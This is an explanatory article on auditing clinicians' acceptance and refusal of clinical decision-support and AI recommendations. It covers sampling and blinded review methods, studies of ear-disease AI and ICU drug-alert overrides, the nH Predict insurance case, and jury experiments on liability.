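Suppose a sepsis alert recommends treatment 1,000 times in three months, and staff follow it 800 times and refuse it 200 times. A review team would do better to draw 40 cases at random from each group than to read only the 200 refusals. Reading only the refusals would miss any recommendations that staff were wrong to follow.

Suppose the reviewers decide that staff were wrong to follow the alert in four of the first 40 cases and wrong to refuse it in ten of the other 40. Scaled up to the full groups, that is about 80 mistaken acceptances and 50 mistaken refusals, even though the error rate is higher for refusals (25% against 10%). A review of refusals alone would therefore have missed the larger group of mistakes. These estimates are rough, because four in 40 is consistent with anything from about 20 to 190 mistaken acceptances. The team should combine results from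 several quarters before deciding which problem is bigger.

The team should also read every case of serious harm, but keep those cases out of the calculation.

Sometimes a team has reason to look more closely at particular clinicians. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Researchers picked the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and drew eight overrides at random from each. They judged 68.2% of these 496 overrides appropriate, a figure that applies only to this group.

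### Judging the decision before the outcome

A reviewer who knows that the patient died will find it hard to call the decision reasonable, even if most clinicians would have made it. The reviewer should therefore see the case in stages.

1. **The record as it stood at the time, without the recommendation.** The reviewer writes down what they would have done.
2. **The recommendation, the protocol in force that day and the clinician's response.** The reviewer rates the decision.
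3. **The outcome.** The reviewer can add comments, but the earlier rating stays.

Someone who won't be rating the case has to prepare the file and remove the clinician's name. If a nurse declined to give fluids at 14:05, a blood result that arrived at 15:10 belongs in the third stage. A result available at 13:30 belongs in the first stage, even if the nurse never opened it. In that case, the file should include a note that the result was unopened, so the reviewers can ask why.

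Reviewers will guess the outcome if every file they get is about a death. Mixing cases that ended in harm with randomly chosen ones makes guessing harder.

Two reviewers should rate each case separately, using criteria written beforehand. For a refused sepsis alert, one criterion might be that refusal is appropriate if the patient had kidney or heart failure and the clinician arranged another treatment within 30 minutes. If the reviewers disagree, they discuss the case, and if they still can't agree, a third reviewer decides. At ten minutes a case, reading 80 cases takes the two reviewers about 27 hours in total.

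The share of cases on which reviewers agree can make them look more consistent than they are. If each of them passes 90% of decisions at random, they will agree 82% of the time by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two such reviewers who agree on 90% of cases have a kappa of only 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A low kappa usually means the criteria are vague, so the team should rewrite them before drawing conclusions about anyone's decisions.

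The reviewers then assign a cause, which determines who gets the finding.

| Cause | Example | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The system's reasoning was wrong | It takes dehydration for sepsis | The developer |
| The data were wrong or late | The record doesn't list the patient's dialysis | The team that runs the record software |
| The protocol did not fit the patient | It has no exception for heart failure | The committee that wrote it |
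| Staff had no time to check | One nurse had nine patients | The ward manager |
| The clinician misjudged the case | A physician dismissed early sepsis as flu | The clinician, with a colleague's help |
| Nothing went wrong | A reasonable decision had a bad result | Nobody |

The last row matters because reviewers who have to name a fault will name one even when there is none. Every other finding needs a named recipient and a date. After the fix, the team should draw a fresh sample to check whether the same cause still appears.

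### Followed or refused, right or wrong

Each reviewed case fits one of eight cells. In this table, a recommendation is right if it suited the patient. Unless a row states otherwise, the examples assume that the protocol tells staff to check for dialysis before giving fluids for sepsis.

| Response and recommendation | Protocol kept | Protocol not kept |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, right | The nurse checks, finds no dialysis and gives fluids. *Use this as an example of good care.* | The nurse skips the check, but the patient isn't on dialysis. *The habit is dangerous, and luck hid it.* |
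| Followed, wrong | The nurse checks, but the record omits the dialysis. *Correct the record, and add a bedside check.* | The nurse skips the check, and the patient is on dialysis. *Find out why she skipped it.* |
| Refused, right | The protocol allows refusal for any past heart problem, but this patient needed the fluids. *The exception is too broad.* | A physician dismisses the alert, and the patient has sepsis. *Find out whether he saw it, believed it and had time to act.* |
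| Refused, wrong | The nurse finds the dialysis, refuses and calls a physician. *Give the software the dialysis data.* | The protocol has no dialysis exception, and the nurse refuses anyway. *Change the protocol.* |

If Adam Hart's account is accurate, his refusal in Nevada belongs in the last cell. A hospital that counted only broken rules would have grouped him with a physician who ignored real sepsis.

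A review of bad outcomes would mostly miss cases where a nurse skipped the check and the patient wasn't harmed. Suppose nurses skip it for 100 patients, three of whom are on dialysis and come to harm. The safety team sees only those three cases, so it can't tell how often nurses skip the check and may conclude that three individuals were careless. A random sample of followed recommendations would show that skipping the check was common, perhaps because the form to record it takes four minutes to load.

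Bad outcomes also follow good decisions, because many of these patients are very ill. Reviewers who see only patients who died cannot know how many others did well after the same decision.

### Errors that begin in agreement

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) recorded clinicians' diagnoses before and after they saw an AI system's answer, which hospitals rarely do. Three professors and ten residents classified 100 photographs of eardrums as showing a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later, they diagnosed the same photographs again with the AI's answer in front of them. The AI diagnosed 95 of the 100 correctly.

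Of the 1,300 first diagnoses, 499 differed from the AI's answer. Clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these cases and rejected it in 104. Readers can also use the published counts to reconstruct the cases in which clinicians agreed with the AI from the start.

| First diagnosis | Second time | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differed from the AI (499) | Accepted the AI's answer (395) | 379 | 16 |
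| Differed from the AI (499) | Rejected the AI's answer (104) | 33 | 71 |
| Matched the AI (801) | Any | 759 | 42 |

Clinicians usually made the correct diagnosis when they accepted the AI's answer and the wrong one when they rejected it. Junior residents did worst when they rejected it, with eight correct diagnoses out of 48. But telling clinicians to stop rejecting the AI's answers would be a mistake, because the AI was wrong in all 33 cases where they rejected its answer and diagnosed correctly. In the 16 cases where they accepted its answer and diagnosed incorrectly, they adopted the AI's error.

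A team that reviewed only the 499 disagreements would miss 42 of the 129 final errors. It would miss most of the cases in which clinicians changed a correct first diagnosis to a wrong one, because in 33 of these 46 cases the first diagnosis had matched the AI's.

In those 33 cases, the clinician was right the first time, the AI displayed the same right answer, and the clinician then chose something else. Yi and colleagues think this probably happened because people read the same image differently on different days, and that the AI had little to do with it. This seems plausible, since the median reading took three seconds. Retraining the AI would not prevent such errors, but having a second person read the image might.

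The counts are only weak evidence for Yi and colleagues' other concern, that the AI misled even the professors. Fifteen of the professors' correct diagnoses became wrong, but they accepted a wrong answer from the AI only twice after initially disagreeing with it. In at least 13 of the 15 cases, then, their final diagnosis wasn't the AI's. A safety team that attributed all 15 errors to automation bias would be trying to fix the wrong problem.

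On a ward, the software often displays its answer before the clinician records one. The 33 cases would then look like ordinary refusals of good advice, and nobody would know that the clinician had initially been right. A hospital can learn more by asking clinicians, in a small random share of cases, to enter their own diagnosis before they see the software's answer.

The clinicians read still photographs and had no patient to examine or treat. They all did the unaided reading first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The researchers also excluded completely normal ears and any image on which two experts had disagreed. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a clinic would find, but any review that starts from disagreements would have the same gap.

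### Overridden drug alerts in intensive care

Between July 2016 and April 2017, researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston reviewed overridden medication alerts in six intensive care units. The alerts came from fixed rules about doses, allergies, drug interactions, age and kidney function. These rules didn't use AI, but the same review method would suit an AI system well.

Two clinical pharmacists independently judged whether 2,448 overrides were appropriate, using criteria written for each type of alert. They agreed on 92.1% of their ratings, with a kappa of 0.89, and consulted an experienced physician when discussion didn't settle a case. To look for harm, another reviewer summarised what happened after each override that led to the patient receiving the drug. Two more reviewers then judged whether the drug had caused an injury. They didn't know whether the pharmacists had called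 the override appropriate, so that rating couldn't influence theirs.

The pharmacists judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. Definite or possible harm followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and a few other differences, the odds of harm were about six times as high after an inappropriate override (95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71).

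This is good evidence that the pharmacists' ratings were meaningful, though it doesn't prove that the overrides caused the harm. Only four of the 56 harmful events were definite. In 36 of the 56, the harm was a change on the heart tracing that raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm but may never cause one. One patient had a cardiac arrest that was possibly related to an earlier override, and died a few days later.

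Inappropriate overrides were riskier, but most of the harm probably followed appropriate ones. If both rates refer to the 1,636 overrides after which patients received the drug, about 43 of the 56 events followed overrides that the pharmacists judged appropriate. A committee that began with the 56 harmed patients would then have spent most of its time reviewing appropriate decisions.

The review also found faults in the alerts themselves. When a physician replaced one anticoagulant with another, the software often treated the old drug as still active and warned about the combination. Half of the overridden kidney alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and most of those were clinically unimportant. The number of alerts had risen about fivefold after the hospital moved to commercial record software in 2015 and lost the adjustments it had made to its old system. Clinicians were overriding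 these alerts because the alerts were bad, and only the people who ran the software could fix them.

AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises another intensive care study, in which the vast majority of more than 47,000 overrides were appropriate. Reviewers also approved almost 90% of overrides of maximum-dose alerts in intensive care, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides*.

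### What a low override rate can hide

Clinicians in the Boston units overrode 88.5% of these alerts, and most of the overrides were justified. A manager who saw only the override rate would not know this and might order more training.

Clinicians overrode warnings about drugs that are unsafe for older patients much less often, at a rate of 2.3%. But the pharmacists judged about 18 of the 21 overrides they reviewed inappropriate. The researchers didn't review the alerts that clinicians accepted, so nobody knows how many of those acceptances were right either.

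In the sepsis example, staff refused 20% of the alerts. The scaled-up results divide the 1,000 recommendations like this.

| | Followed | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 720 | 50 | 770 |
| Wrong recommendations | 80 | 150 | 230 |

Staff caught 150 of the 230 wrong recommendations, or 65%. Suppose that in the next quarter the alert is just as good, but the ward is short of nurses. Staff refuse only 60 of the 230 wrong recommendations, or 26%, and 40 of the right ones. As a result, 170 patients get a treatment they shouldn't have, up from 80. Yet the override rate has halved to 10%, which would look like progress on a dashboard.

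The rate could also have halved because the developer improved the alert, or because someone added a password to the refusal screen. To tell these apart, the hospital should use its reviews to report both the share of wrong recommendations that staff refused and the share of right ones that they followed.

It also helps to ask how an override rate was calculated. In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025) had a language model diagnose 6,689 past heart and circulation cases, then used a formula, rather than clinicians' decisions, to determine which diagnoses counted as overridden. They report that their framework cut overrides from 87.64% to 33.29%, and describe this as better alignment with clinicians.

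The formula adds up the model's own statement of its confidence, the similarity between its diagnosis and the recorded one, and a score for length. If the total falls below a threshold, the case is an "override". For diagnoses that the model rates as moderately transparent, it is

score = 0.6 × confidence + 0.3 × similarity + 0.1 × length

and the threshold is 0.65. Length scores 1 for a diagnosis of 30 to 100 characters and 0.7 for any other. Take a diagnosis with a confidence score of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.3. At 30 characters it scores 0.67, and the formula accepts it. At 29 characters it scores 0.64 and becomes an override.

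Yu and colleagues lowered the rate by adjusting settings such as these thresholds. They plan to compare the results with real physicians' decisions in later work. Until then, the lower rate shows only that the new settings accept more diagnoses, not that physicians would trust them or that patients would be safer if physicians did.

### Pressure to match nH Predict

Staff may also follow a system they don't trust because they could lose their jobs for refusing. In the best-known example, NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the US health insurer UnitedHealth, used software called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need nursing-home rehabilitation. The software compares each patient with about six million others in a database.

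NaviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted, and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). When employees argued that a patient needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. Employees who didn't follow the predictions could lose their jobs, according to the reporters' summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*.

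The 1% was an overall target, but it let very few patients stay much longer than predicted. If a case manager has 100 patients with a predicted stay of 17 days each, the target allows 17 extra days in total. Three patients who each need another six days would exceed that, and the case manager would have to send someone else home earlier than predicted to meet the target.

In KFF Health News's *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, a company spokesman said that nH Predict isn't used to make coverage decisions and that its predictions "are estimates only". But the STAT journalists Ross and Herman obtained records in which a NaviHealth medical director cited the software's estimate of 16.6 days while arguing that a patient no longer qualified for coverage. She was denied payment two days later. Staff will treat an estimate as an instruction if their employer measures them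 against it, whatever its official purpose.

An override rate from such a workplace would be close to zero and would not show whether the predictions were right. Appeal results don't show this either. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. The 90% figure covers only appealed denials, so it is not the algorithm's error rate, although people often quote it as such. If there were 100,000 denials, 200 patients would have appealed and 180 would have won. The other 99,800 denials could nearly all be right or nearly all be wrong. Finding out requires reviewing a random sample of them, and a 90% reversal rate is alarming enough to justify doing so.

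### How jurors judge a clinician who disagreed with the AI

Clinicians may also agree with an AI system to protect themselves in court. In a 2025 experiment described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might react. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed in one case and a chest abnormality in another. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI.

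| What participants read about the brain bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Bernstein calls the increase when the AI was right an "AI penalty", and suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right. Telling people about the AI's errors made them more lenient. A hospital that reviews both followed and refused recommendations will have error rates for its own patients, which are more relevant to a case than the manufacturer's.

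How the radiologist uses the AI also seems to matter. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a later mock trial with nearly 300 jurors. Some heard about a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, while others heard about one who read it both before and after. The second group was less inclined to blame the radiologist, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

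The penalty extends beyond radiology and American jurors. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to imagine that a patient with ovarian cancer had come to harm after chemotherapy. The researchers included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Participants rated how reasonable the treating physician's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

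All three groups judged a physician more harshly for rejecting than for accepting AI advice that matched standard care. When the AI advised a nonstandard dose, accepting or rejecting the advice made no real difference to their judgments. The American results match those of an earlier experiment with 2,000 US adults, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*.

The American ratings also show the effect of the AI's advice when the treatment stays the same. In both versions, the physician gave the nonstandard dose and the patient was harmed. The physician scored 5.16 when following the AI's recommendation and 4.74 when acting against it.

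These were short written cases, without the expert witnesses, cross-examination and jury deliberation of a real trial. Tacconelli and colleagues also used only one scenario. They see their results as reassuring, because fear of lawsuits may not stop physicians from using AI. The results are less reassuring for someone who needs clinicians to refuse bad advice, because a physician who is unsure whether to refuse has a legal reason to go along with the software. The hospital shouldn't add a disciplinary reason as well.

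### Review records in discipline and in court

There is a strong case for giving a court the log of what the software recommended, when the recommendation appeared on the screen and what the clinician did. A patient who has been harmed needs this information, and it can also show that a clinician was not at fault. After the infant's death at Penda, a record of whether the alerts had appeared would have been fairer to everyone than a guess. Yu and colleagues also argue that recording why a physician accepted or refused a recommendation helps to show that the physician used independent judgement.

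Some of this evidence will exist even if a hospital conducts no reviews. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 paper, reports that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the images themselves. It also cites a survey of breast radiologists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

The reviewers' opinions need more protection than the log. If the word "inappropriate" on a review form can be used in a disciplinary hearing, reviewers will hesitate to write it about a colleague, and staff will give the vaguest reason the refusal screen allows. The hospital would then lose the information the review was meant to collect. Many US states protect hospital peer review from lawsuits to some extent, but the rules vary, and the protection usually doesn't cover the patient's record. A hospital should ask its lawyers what is protected before the first review.

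Ratings of individual clinicians are also based on very few cases. If all 62 clinicians in the Harvard-affiliated practices were equally good, with 32% of each one's overrides inappropriate, and eight overrides were reviewed for each, four or five clinicians would still have at least five rated inappropriate by chance. A manager who disciplined them would be punishing clinicians who were no worse than their colleagues.

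The opposing argument is that some conduct is too dangerous to treat as a lesson. A physician who approves 200 renewals in ten minutes hasn't read them. A nurse who records a dialysis check she never did has falsified the record, and the next nurse may rely on it. Patients would be right to object if a hospital knew about such conduct and did nothing because it had promised staff a blame-free review.

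A hospital can handle both by separating reviews from investigations. Reviewers look for causes and send their findings to the people who can fix them, with the clinician's name removed where possible. The hospital opens an investigation only for conduct on a short written list, such as falsifying a record, hiding an error or repeatedly skipping a check after a warning. Investigators start from the logs and interview the people involved, without using the reviewers' ratings. Staff should see the list before the reviews begin.

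Neither refusing a recommendation nor accepting one that turned out to be wrong should be on that list. The clinician should also be able to read the reviewers' reasons and answer them, because the record may leave out what mattered most. If nobody had written down the dialysis catheter that Hart saw below his patient's collarbone, two careful reviewers could have concluded that he was wrong to refuse.
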